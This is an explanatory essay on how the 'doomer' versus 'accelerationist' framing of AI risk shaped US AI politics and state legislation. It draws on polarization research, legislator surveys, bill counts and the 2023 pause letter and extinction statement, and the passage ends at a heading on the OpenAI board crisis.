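# Camps and binary framing in AI safety politics, and what they did to legislation

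## What camps, frames and polarization mean

Since 2023, journalists, campaigners and politicians in the United States have often described the argument over artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest between two sides. The sides are "doomers", a usually hostile label for people who think advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible with few rules. Over the same years, American legislators wrote, amended, passed and defeated many AI bills. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models, but the governor vetoed it. A narrower bill by the same state senator, SB 53, became law a year later.

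It is hard to tell whether sorting the AI debate into two sides changed what became law, because AI companies also lobbied, party majorities differed from place to place, governors had their own motives, and some of the bills had real faults. Some terms from political science, which people tend to confuse in everyday talk, help separate these causes.

### Camps and binary framing

A camp is a group that others treat, or that treats itself, as one side of the AI dispute, regardless of its members' individual views. Binary framing means presenting a dispute with many positions as a choice between two sides. It presents one disagreement as the one that counts, and people whose views don't fit either side are assigned to one or left out.

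Different accounts divide the field into different pairs of sides. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, wrote about a split between AI safety and AI ethics, two overlapping communities of researchers and advocates. In the stereotype, safety people worry only about extinction and ethics people only about present harms such as bias. Bristow and colleagues accept that there are real differences between the two. Safety researchers generally expect that someone will eventually build AI systems that nobody can control, while ethics researchers generally think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. But both communities distrust the companies' commitment to responsible development, and they back many of the same policy proposals. Many other people, such as open-source developers, security professionals, start-up investors and libertarians,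 belong to neither community.

*The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a study of how people talk about AI risk, divides the field into people focused on existential risk, accelerationists, and critical AI scholars. These groups are a sensible way to divide the debate, but the study is based on one founding text from each, so it gives little evidence of how many people belong to them.

Some evidence suggests that the binary picture does fit at least part of the debate. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions, with the reasoning behind them, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers and checked whether one person could hold both. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs on existential risk, 37% of those on jobs, and 26% of those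 on AI's effect on human relationships. So experts do form two opposed sides on existential risk, at least among the guests one host invited.

Those guests disagreed mostly about forecasts and about cause and effect. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI is uncontrollable in the long run, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. A view about risk doesn't settle a person's position on a bill, though binary framing treats it as if it did. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can still want companies to publish their safety tests, and someone who thinks it likely can still find a particular bill useless.

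### Polarization and sorting

Issue polarization is growing distance between groups' positions on a policy. Affective polarization is growing dislike between groups, and it can rise while positions stay where they were. In *Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes*, Levendusky and Malhotra report an experiment in which people read or watched news stories about a deeply divided public. These people came to think the public was more divided and moderated their own positions in reaction to the extremes they saw, but they also came to dislike the other party more. If the same holds for AI, frequent stories about doomers and accelerationists could make it harder for the two groups to deal with each other without pushing opinions on AI rules further apart. It may not hold, because the AI camps have had only a few years to develop the kind of loyalties that Democrats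 and Republicans have built up over generations.

Sorting happens when separate opinions and identities line up, so that knowing one predicts the others. Suppose 100 people are asked whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, and whether the government should restrict what AI companies may build. Fifty say yes and fifty say no to each question. Sorting can increase without changing those totals, as people's answers to one question become better predictors of their answers to the other.

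Fifty people say yes to each question. If *a* people say yes to both, then 50 − *a* say yes only to the first, 50 − *a* say yes only to the second, and *a* say no to both. The correlation between the answers is (*a* − 25)/25, which is 0 when the answers are unrelated and 1 when everyone gives the same answer to both questions.

| Link between answers | Yes to both | Yes to catastrophe only | Yes to restriction only | No to both | Correct guesses of the second answer from the first |
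|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 of 100 |
| Moderate (0.4) | 35 | 15 | 15 | 35 | 70 of 100 |
| Strong (0.8) | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90 of 100 |
| Complete (1) | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 of 100 |

A pollster asking either question at any stage gets 50% and reports that opinion has not moved. Yet in the top row there are four equal groups and in the bottom row there are two camps. (Individuals did move. Going from the top row to the bottom takes at least 50 people changing one answer each, but half of them change in each direction, so the totals hide it.)

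The restriction has 50 supporters in every row, so sorting alone would not change the result of a show of hands, but it does change who the supporters are. In the top row, 25 of them do not expect a catastrophe and can argue for the restriction to other skeptics on the skeptics' own terms. The bottom row has no such supporters. Bristow and colleagues use the term "surprising validators" for people who break with their own side on some point and so help the two sides understand each other. Complete sorting removes them. If the two halves also match the two political parties, whichever party holds the majority decides the matter, and persuasion can change little.

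Scholars have long disagreed about whether Americans have polarized or only sorted. Morris Fiorina, a Stanford political scientist, has argued for two decades that they have only sorted. In Stanford Magazine's *Polarization Is Not the Problem*, he describes polarization as a shrinking middle and growing tails, and finds no such change in how citizens have described their own ideology since the 1970s. Writing for the Hoover Institution, he adds that sorting leaves a middle that neither party welcomes, and that politicians have sorted far more thoroughly than ordinary voters. In *An Era of Unstable Majorities Continues* (2024), he still saw no reason in the data to retract his view. Others, notably Alan Abramowitz of Emory University, respond that the politically engaged part of the public has moved apart. For AI laws, the difference between politicians and voters may matter most, because legislators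 and professional advocates could divide into camps while most voters had never heard of those camps.

### Party cues

Voters and legislators rarely study a bill in detail, and many rely on party cues, which are signals of where a party or its leaders stand. Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003) reports the best-known experiments on how far this reliance can go.

In the first of Cohen's four studies, 48 liberal and 31 conservative students read what looked like a newspaper report on a state welfare proposal. Half read about a generous plan, with almost $800 a month for a family with one child, full medical insurance, food stamps, and a guaranteed job when benefits ended after eight years. The rest read about a harsh one, with $250 a month, partial insurance and a lifetime limit of 18 months. Cohen also varied whether the report said that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans backed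 the plan, or the reverse. The students then rated their support for the plan from 1 to 7.

Party endorsement affected ratings far more than the plan's content did. Liberals averaged 5.46 when Democrats backed the plan and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservatives averaged 5.49 when Republicans backed it and 2.69 when Republicans opposed it. Whether the plan was generous or harsh had no detectable effect of its own on either group. Liberals rated the harsh plan 5.70 when Democrats endorsed it, slightly higher than the generous plan with the same endorsement.

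These students were capable of judging the plans. In the second study, liberals who saw no endorsement preferred the generous plan by 4.75 to 3.31. When the plans carried endorsements, liberals preferred a harsh Democratic plan to a generous Republican one by 5.00 to 3.20, and those who knew more about welfare were swayed just as much as those who knew less. In the third study, students who saw endorsements recalled as many details and reported as much effort as those who did not. The fourth study suggests that endorsements changed how students saw the policy itself. Students told that Democrats opposed a job training program described it as stingier and more conservative, and 71% wrote editorials against it, while 76% of the others wrote in favor.

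Throughout, the students denied that their party had influenced them. In the first study, they rated the proposal's details 5.71 out of 7 as a source of their opinion, and the views of typical party members 3.25.

Cohen's experiments compared a party endorsement with none, or with the opposite one, but did not test the effect of telling people how divided the parties are. James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus reported such a test in a 2013 article, *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*. They surveyed Americans about offshore oil and gas drilling and about the DREAM Act, a bill offering legal status to some immigrants who came to the country as children. Respondents read arguments for and against, which earlier testing had rated strong or weak. Some read nothing about the parties, some read that the parties leaned opposite ways but had members on both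 sides, and others read that the parties were far apart and each mostly united.

When respondents had no party information, or read that the parties were only mildly divided, they tended to side with the stronger argument, even against their own party. When they read that the parties were far apart, they followed their party whichever argument was better, and felt more confident in their opinions. The parties leaned the same way in both descriptions, so describing them as further apart was enough to make a good argument less persuasive. This is the closest experimental match to binary framing, and the main reason to suspect that the doomer-versus-accelerationist story could affect legislation at all.

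Later work suggests the effect is smaller, or at least more conditional. Cohen chose students with strong party loyalties and gave them invented policies with lopsided endorsements. Skytte, in *The effect of real-news party cues*, tested 70 real news articles about policy proposals, with and without their party cues, on 12,177 Americans and found mostly modest effects. Chong and Mullinix (2019) found that on many issues voters respond to a policy's substance as much as to its sponsor, or more. Party influence is strong when a policy is unfamiliar or hard to place ideologically, and it fades once voters can work out the consequences. In two large experiments, Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, found that giving people information about a policy weakens the influence of party cues, while getting them to think harder does not.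 The NOMIS Foundation's summary of their work, *Policy over party*, reports that the size of the effect also varied by issue.

An AI safety bill in 2024 was very unfamiliar and hard to place politically, so these experiments suggest that cues should have had an unusually strong influence on opinions about it. But the experiments all tested ordinary citizens. Legislators have staff and expert testimony, which should make them rely less on cues, but their careers depend on their party, which should make them rely more on cues. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

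### Issue ownership and advocacy coalitions

A party "owns" an issue when voters trust it more than the other party to handle that issue, as Americans have tended to trust Republicans on crime and Democrats on the environment. Neither party owned AI when it became a political issue. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) point out in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that the way legislators define an AI problem can give one party ownership of it. If they treat a bill as a matter of policing or consumer protection, the parties' existing positions on that subject carry over to the bill. A bill can become partisan this way without anyone using the word "doomer", so issue ownership is an alternative to the camps as an explanation for partisan division.

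The advocacy coalition framework, which the political scientist Paul Sabatier set out in the late 1980s and developed with Hank Jenkins-Smith, explains policy as the work of lasting alliances. In any established policy area, officials, lobbyists, researchers and journalists form a few coalitions, each held together for a decade or more by shared beliefs. The most basic of these beliefs are general values, followed by views on how serious the problem is and who should act, and then details such as the size of a fine. Coalitions will trade the details but hardly ever give up the rest. Major policy change usually requires an outside shock, slow learning, or a stalemate that hurts everyone. Sabatier and colleagues also described a "devil shift", the tendency to see opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are.

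Coalitions have barely formed on a new subject. Some participants share beliefs, while others do not yet know what they want. Jacobson and colleagues note that this leaves room for unexpected alliances. Members of a coalition coordinate, whereas a camp may exist only because other people keep describing it. But a camp can become a coalition. Bristow and colleagues worried that binary stereotypes could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, and the framework suggests how that could happen. If people choose their allies by camp while coalitions are still forming, the alliances may long outlast the label.

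### How a bill becomes law, and who falls under it

Most of the bills in question came from state legislatures. A bill goes first to committees, small groups of legislators who hold hearings and can amend the text before the full chamber votes. Much of the bargaining happens there, because a sponsor will often accept cuts to win a committee's votes or satisfy an opponent. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the governor then signs or vetoes it. In California, two thirds of each chamber can override a veto, but the legislature has not done so since around 1980. The governor can therefore stop a bill that both chambers have passed, so sponsors write bills with the governor in mind.

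Preemption is when federal law overrides state law. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from acting on a subject altogether. A state-law moratorium on AI would be such a ban, stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. A data center moratorium is a separate measure that halts data center construction.

Many AI bills cover only frontier models, the most capable of their time, so they need a way to identify them. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, but developers know roughly how much computation a training run will use because they have to pay for it. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A chip that sustains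 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,000 years to perform that many, and 10,000 such chips would take about 116 days.

The amount of computation used to train a model is an imperfect measure of how dangerous it is. As training methods improve, developers get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually covers models that are no longer unusually capable and misses smaller ones that are. Some bills therefore add a test of training cost or of the developer's revenue, which also keeps universities and small companies out. The threshold also affects the politics, because it determines who has a direct stake in the bill. A start-up whose models use a hundredth of the threshold has no duties as a developer under the bill, even if its founders have heard otherwise.

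### Testing for an effect of framing

Framing could have changed who allied with whom on any of these bills, what the bill ended up requiring, and whether it passed. These effects should be considered separately, because a label might break up an alliance without changing the bill's text, or a bill might pass because it lost its strongest provisions.

In coalitions, the best evidence of framing comes from groups that wanted similar rules but would not work together, and from groups that opposed a bill in which they had nothing at stake. When a company fights a bill that would cost it money, its interests are enough to explain why. A researcher or small developer who opposes a bill as a doomer project, even though it would never affect them, is better evidence of framing. But they may also fear that later laws will reach further or that large developers will stop releasing models that others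 build on.

The evidence that substance drove changes to a bill is in its successive versions and the record of who asked for each change. An amendment that fixes a vague definition, or removes a penalty that companies called ruinous, points to faults in the bill or to lobbying. Framing is the better explanation when sponsors drop or rename something mainly because it sounds like one camp's cause, but keep the legal duties much the same.

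The effect of framing on whether a bill passes is the hardest to judge. The ideal evidence would be two bills that differed only in framing, with nearly the same content and the same legislature, governor and lobbying. No American case meets that standard. SB 1047 and SB 53 come fairly close, since they shared a sponsor, a governor and a Democratic majority, so party control cannot explain why one failed and the other passed. But their contents also differed, as did what the industry was willing to accept.

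The effects of money and framing are also hard to separate because money pays for framing. If an industry group buys advertisements that call a bill's supporters doomers, the label matters to the extent that it wins votes ordinary lobbying would not have won. A sudden party split on an issue that had not divided the parties, soon after party leaders adopted one camp's language, would suggest that it did. If the votes instead followed the same lines as earlier fights over privacy or consumer protection, the camps probably made little difference.

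Officials' statements about their own motives are weak evidence either way. Governors write veto messages for the public, and people can be sincerely wrong about their own reasons, as Cohen's students were when they believed they had judged the policy on its details.

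## State AI laws before the camps formed, 2019–2022

American states passed AI laws for several years before most legislators had heard of doomers or accelerationists. These early laws covered particular uses of AI, such as scoring criminal defendants or screening job applicants, and did not regulate the developers of large models. They show how far the two parties divided over AI without the camps' influence.

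Jacobson and colleagues counted 19 AI measures that states enacted from 2019 to 2022. Most set up study commissions, encouraged innovation or built state expertise, and only six created new rules. The researchers examined five of those six, from Idaho, Illinois and Colorado, and surveyed state legislators.

### What legislators thought in 2021

A December 2021 survey went by email to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2%. Nobody from California or Texas took part. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators, and those who answered were probably more interested in AI policy than their colleagues.

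Respondents gave similar answers to general questions regardless of party. About 96% wanted careful management of AI, and 65% thought it better to start regulating now than to wait. Support for requiring risk assessments for certain AI products, at 45% overall, was also similar across parties. The parties differed more on who should regulate AI and on particular uses of it.

| Share of legislators who agreed | Democrats | Republicans |
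|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Government should regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: predictive policing | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: automating labor | 30% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: online recommendations | 53% | 48% |
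| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

Most Republicans who did not want formal regulation wanted the government to monitor companies and offer incentives. Only 8% of Republicans would have left companies to regulate themselves. The parties differed most over policing and weapons, where they already disagreed, and hardly at all over self-driving cars.

The sample included about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a gap between the parties on a yes-or-no question has to reach roughly 18 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The gap over formal regulation is well above that. The apparent agreement on whether to start regulating now is less certain, because a sample this small could miss a real gap of ten points.

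### Four ways a bill became partisan

Jacobson and colleagues argue that a bill on a new subject can trigger party loyalties through the problem it claims to solve, the policy tool it uses, the stakeholders who speak for and against it, and the policy area it seems to belong to.

Idaho's law shows how the definition of a problem can affect a bill. In 2019 the state became the first to legislate on AI in pretrial risk assessment, software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, first proposed requiring proof that such tools were free of bias. Supporters said the software let in racial bias. One legislator denied that such bias existed, and a representative of the state's criminal defense lawyers called it a theoretical problem compared with the real unfairness of cash bail. The bill narrowly passed committee. Chaney then dropped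 the bias requirement and kept the transparency requirement, which let the public inspect the documents behind these tools and barred vendors from refusing by claiming trade secrets. The Republican-dominated legislature passed this version unanimously. The new argument won votes, but the bill had also lost its most demanding requirement, so it is unclear how much the argument alone achieved.

A 2019 Illinois law required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyze their video interviews. Both parties backed it, and two Chamber of Commerce representatives registered their support. Under a 2021 amendment, employers that relied on AI alone to select applicants for in-person interviews had to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires to the state. The amendment carried no penalty, and a Republican legislator defended it as "dipping our toe in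 the water", but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

Jacobson and colleagues suspected from the Illinois votes that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans could accept a notice requirement because it cost businesses little and implicitly approved the use of AI in hiring, while Democrats could accept it as a first step toward stronger rules. One Democrat warned that notice alone might give employers cover without preventing discrimination.

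Colorado passed two laws a year apart, and very different groups testified at their hearings. The 2021 law barred insurers from using algorithms that discriminate by race, sex and other traits, and required them to test their own systems. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or sought sweeping changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups spoke in favor. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines.

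In 2022 Colorado paused purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools and set interim rules for its use. The bill was tougher than the insurance law, yet Republicans split over it, and some who had spoken strongly against the insurance law voted yes. Six academics testified, all in favor. Only two witnesses opposed the bill, one of them from Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition. The state's association of police chiefs wanted a pause on new purchases until there were rules.

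Industry could also push Republicans toward regulation. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail bonds, was central to drafting Idaho's bill. Risk assessment software threatened its members' business, because courts that trust risk scores have less need for cash bail.

The remaining trigger is the policy area, or "policy subsystem", meaning the officials, lobbyists and habits of argument attached to a subject such as insurance or education. AI had no subsystem, so a sponsor had some choice about where to place a bill. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". It resembles the older idea of venue shopping, in which campaigners look for the committee, court or agency most likely to agree with them, but here the sponsor chooses the subject under which people will argue about the bill. The Colorado facial recognition bill covered schools as well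 as police, which kept it from becoming another fight about policing. In Idaho, a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance program. This interested legislators who had opposed the bill, because it now seemed to concern the state's use of software in general.

The researchers worked from votes, hearings and speeches, so their claim that sponsors chose these subjects strategically is an inference. They also cannot tell from these cases which trigger mattered most. Colorado's two laws differed in the problem, the tool, the witnesses and the policy area, any of which could explain the Republican votes in 2022. The study covers only enacted laws, so it leaves out the bills that party conflict killed, where the triggers may have been strongest.

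### Why cooperation narrowed

Jacobson and colleagues think the bipartisan period was ending by the time they wrote. AI had become tied to issues associated with one party or the other. Developers, who had sent few witnesses to the early hearings, had learned to coordinate their lobbying. Legislators had moved from notice and consent to stronger tools. The dangers had also become more concrete, which reduced the uncertainty that had made both parties willing to defer to academics.

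This account is plausible, but most of it concerns years after their data end. In the years the data cover, Illinois moved toward partisan conflict and Colorado moved away from it. None of the reasons they give involves the camps.

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) uses a wider sample that includes failed bills. It covers 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which states enacted 27, and over 1,700 individual votes from 32 final-passage roll calls. At first the parties divided less over AI than over other subjects, but by 2022 the average AI vote was more partisan than the average vote overall. The sample of roll calls is small, and the researchers offer no firm explanation for the trend.

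Two coders sorted the bills into those that protected consumers, for instance by banning discriminatory algorithms, and the rest, which mostly promoted economic development. On consumer protection bills, Democrats had a predicted 99.8% chance of voting yes and Republicans an 84% chance. More conservative legislators were also less likely to vote yes, even after accounting for party. On the other bills, neither party nor ideology made a clear difference.

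There was a gap, but a typical Republican still voted for the kind of AI bill that divided the parties most. The figures come from final votes, though, and legislative leaders seldom bring a bill to one unless they expect it to pass. Republican opposition to bills that never reached the floor could have been much stronger.

Party was a weaker predictor of which states adopted AI laws. States where Democrats held the governorship and both chambers were somewhat more likely to adopt one, but the result was only marginally significant. The governor's party, the legislature's average ideology and the state's vote for Donald Trump had no significant association with adoption. States were less likely to act when unemployment or inflation was high, perhaps because legislators feared looking indifferent to lost jobs. The inflation result is fragile because it relies on the national rate, which has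 only one value per year over a short period.

In *Making AI policy*, Grossmann (2025) asked Parinandi whether legislators were treating AI as a massive risk or a normal policy problem, and Parinandi said a fairly normal one. He attributed this to the influence of large companies that saw AI as a source of profit. He was speaking in August 2025, nearly a year after the veto of SB 1047, so in his view talk of extinction had still not reached most state lawmaking.

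### Testing stories on legislators

Two members of the Jacobson team had already tried to measure how framing affects legislators. In late 2021, they worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators an invitation to a webinar on AI, randomly assigning each legislator one of six versions (Schiff and Schiff 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet. A control group got only basic information about the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on the material and who registered for or attended the webinar.

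Legislators who were emailed a story were 30% more likely to engage than the control group, and expert information worked just as well. It made no difference in either party whether the email stressed economic competition or social and ethical harm. Legislators in states that had not yet passed an AI law engaged more than others.

The emails are better evidence about legislators than the party-cue experiments, which tested ordinary citizens. But they measured only which messages attract attention, and a legislator can click on a story about a wrongful arrest and then vote against regulating facial recognition. None of the emails described AI as a fight between two sides or linked a position to a party. The results suggest that in 2021 neither the economic nor the ethical framing of AI was partisan, which is consistent with the survey answers from the same months.

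### Bill counts since 2023

The number of state AI bills then rose from 132 in 2023 to 470 in 2024, according to VCU RISE, a research institute at Virginia Commonwealth University. *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) attributed 173 of the 260 measures introduced in the first half of 2025 to Democrats, 84 to Republicans and three to both.

In the Brookings Institution study *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) examined 385 bills tracked up to October 2025 to find which combinations of conditions went with many or few bills. States with many bills either leaned Democratic and had younger populations, or were rich and had a Democratic governor. States with few bills either leaned Republican, or had older populations and either low incomes or a Republican governor.

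Legislative resources, as well as party, may help explain this pattern. Langehennig (2025), in *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, compared bill counts from 2023 and 2024 with the staff, pay and session length of 43 legislatures. Democrats controlled six of the ten best-resourced legislatures, and Republicans controlled eight of the ten worst-resourced. A part-time legislature with few staff will produce fewer bills on a technical subject whatever its members believe. Idaho, an early regulator, introduced a single AI bill in that period, while Republican-controlled Texas ranked seventh.

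A count of bills gives a study commission the same weight as a ban. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study*, used keywords to find 3,124 AI bills among about 1.45 million state bills, then classified them using a language model with human checks. They labeled 61.7% as regulatory and a quarter as purely procedural, meaning the bills only ordered a study, a report or a task force. A high bill count therefore doesn't show that a state has committed itself to any rules on AI.

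States that introduced many AI bills did not necessarily pass them. In a follow-up, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) found that 38.6% of bills on responsible governance had passed, compared with 15.5% of those on transparency and trust and an even smaller share of those protecting individuals. Bills tended not to pass in rich, Democratic-leaning states, among others. The researchers suspect that local technology companies resisted the bills, but did not test this.

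Trackers count state AI laws differently, so totals are comparable only within one tracker. Dawson and colleagues counted 22 measures passed by June 27, 2025, whereas Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 121 AI laws enacted by July 1 of the same year. By Brennen's count, 61% of states under full Republican control and 69% of those under full Democratic control had enacted an AI law in 2026 by July 1. About a third of the laws enacted in 2025 and in 2026 had sponsors from both parties.

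Some subjects were still becoming less partisan. In 2025, only California and New York, both Democratic, passed laws on companion chatbots. In the first half of 2026, eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control passed them, though Republican-backed bills tended to have stricter age checks and more parental oversight. Frontier model rules did not spread in the same way. By July 2026, California and New York had enacted safety laws for frontier developers and the Illinois legislature had passed one. Democrats controlled all three states.

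## The 2023 pause letter and the naming of the camps

AI researchers had split over which risks deserve attention well before most legislators heard about it. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, described a "fuzzy split" between people working on near-term problems, such as bias, and people working on long-term ones, such as systems that outperform humans at most tasks. They warned that a perceived split can become a real one. Their example was nanotechnology, where a public quarrel in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, two of its leading figures, left people with a lasting caricature of the field. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls a 2022 talk in which Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, compared the two communities to the feuding Judean liberation fronts in a Monty Python film.

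Few people outside the field followed this quarrel until 2023. Between March and November of that year, the public learned names for the sides through an open letter, a one-sentence statement, a manifesto and a boardroom fight.

### The pause letter and its critics

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, wrote *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) after consulting AI researchers. In the letter, dated March 22, the signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. GPT-4 was eight days old. The signatories wanted labs to use the pause to write shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit, and they called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree to a pause quickly. Other AI research could continue.

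Besides a pause, the signatories asked for new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems, watermarks to distinguish real media from synthetic, audits, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. The dangers they listed included propaganda and lost jobs as well as nonhuman minds that might replace people.

Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that more than 1,100 people had signed by March 29, and the institute counted 27,565 signatures by May 5. The best-known signers were Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The economist Daron Acemoglu also signed, as did Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that some early signatures were fake, including those of Yann LeCun and China's president, Xi Jinping.

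The first work cited in the letter's footnotes was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and others, who did not want to be associated with the letter. In a reply on March 31, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with several of its recommendations, including watermarks, but said that alarm and hype overshadowed them. They objected that the letter omitted existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They traced its talk of powerful digital minds to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present choices, and called it a dangerous ideology. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs and to hold them accountable for what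 their products put out. They also rejected the idea that society could choose only how fast to race toward larger models.

Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, answered the complaint about the citation by saying that citing someone meant only that they supported that one sentence. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) addressed other objections. It called present harms "deeply concerning" and suggested measuring a model's power by the amount of computation used in its training run. Legislators later used the same measure to decide which developers their bills would cover.

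A bill could have combined much of the letter and the reply. Both groups wanted watermarks and developer accountability, and both said that unelected technology executives should not make these decisions. They disagreed about the pause and, more bitterly, about why to act at all. Newspapers mostly reported the disagreement. No major lab paused, and the institute did not return to the idea on a similar scale until its 2025 statement on superintelligence.

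### The extinction statement

On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the much shorter *Statement on AI Risk*. In a single sentence, its signatories declare that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center kept it short because people found it hard to voice their worries about the most severe risks, and it wanted them to see how many others shared those worries.

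Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more than 350 people had signed the extinction statement by the day of its release. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner whose work underlies modern AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. None of the three appears among the prominent signatories of the pause letter, whose proposed pause would have halted their companies' main work. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that Meta's leaders had not signed the statement.

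A sentence that proposed no policy could attract both people who wanted to stop the labs and people who ran them. That breadth made it influential but also made critics suspicious. Bristow and colleagues list the ways talk of extinction can benefit a company. It makes the product sound powerful, helps with recruiting and investment, and may steer regulators toward rules that only large firms can afford, or toward hypothetical systems instead of those on sale. None of this shows that the signatories were insincere or wrong, but it gave people on the ethics side a reason to distrust a cause that executives had embraced. Two critics argued in Scientific American that the real threat was wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, not an imagined power to wipe out humanity.

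Some people still worked across the divide. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety called it crucial to address the harms AI was already causing, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, named misuse and misinformation among the immediate risks. VentureBeat reported that Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind had both signed a separate statement against AI harms. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, shared the statement and the position of a working group she belonged to, which held that present harms and uncertain future hazards both needed urgent attention.

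### Andreessen and the accelerationists

By June, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was using the word "doomer." Gordon (2023), in *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen*, reported that he attacked doomers and what he called the thought police in a 7,000-word essay.

The other side already had a name, effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The movement began on Twitter in May 2022, when a user calling himself Beff Jezos announced it, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that supplied many of the people and much of the money in AI safety. Beff Jezos was the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had led quantum machine learning work at Google's research division. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon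 and the e/acc Movement*, the investor Joe Lonsdale presented e/acc as a counterforce to doomers and to people who want less economic growth.

Verdon, writing as Beff in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, began his argument with physics. He wrote that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture more energy and put it to use. Life is one such arrangement, and intelligence is a faster version of the same process. He counted capitalism as a form of intelligence because it directs resources to where they are useful. He also used the geneticist Ronald Fisher's result that a population adapts faster when its members vary more. Regulation, he argued, slows adaptation by making firms and technologies more alike, and officials cannot foresee the effects of their rules in so complex a system. He concluded that people should let markets find the uses of a new technology. He had no special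 attachment to biological bodies and expected intelligence to move into other materials.

One reader objected to inferring what people should do from what the universe favors, imagining a doctor who won't treat a cancer patient because her nutrients will feed younger organisms. Another gap is that trying many things and keeping what works is a good method only if someone survives the failures to carry on, and people worried about extinction doubt that anyone would.

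Most people who wanted faster AI did not rely on arguments from physics. Andreessen's "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto," published on October 16, based its case on growth, abundance and lives saved. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) quoted his claim that a pause which allowed preventable deaths "is a form of murder." He wrote that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people. 404 Media quoted his list of these enemies, which included existential risk, sustainability, social responsibility, the precautionary principle, trust and safety, tech ethics and risk management.

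Andreessen put the ideas of AI safety and AI ethics on one list seven months after the two communities had publicly fallen out. A columnist in Fortune (2023) who liked his optimism complained that he had left no room between his own extreme position and the opposite one. The columnist argued that risk management and ethics could shape the route to abundance without blocking it. Axios described a debate that often split into two sides, one wanting a pause or tight restrictions and the other opposing limits. It added that a separate camp of critics, many of them academics, dismissed both as hype.

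### The OpenAI board crisis

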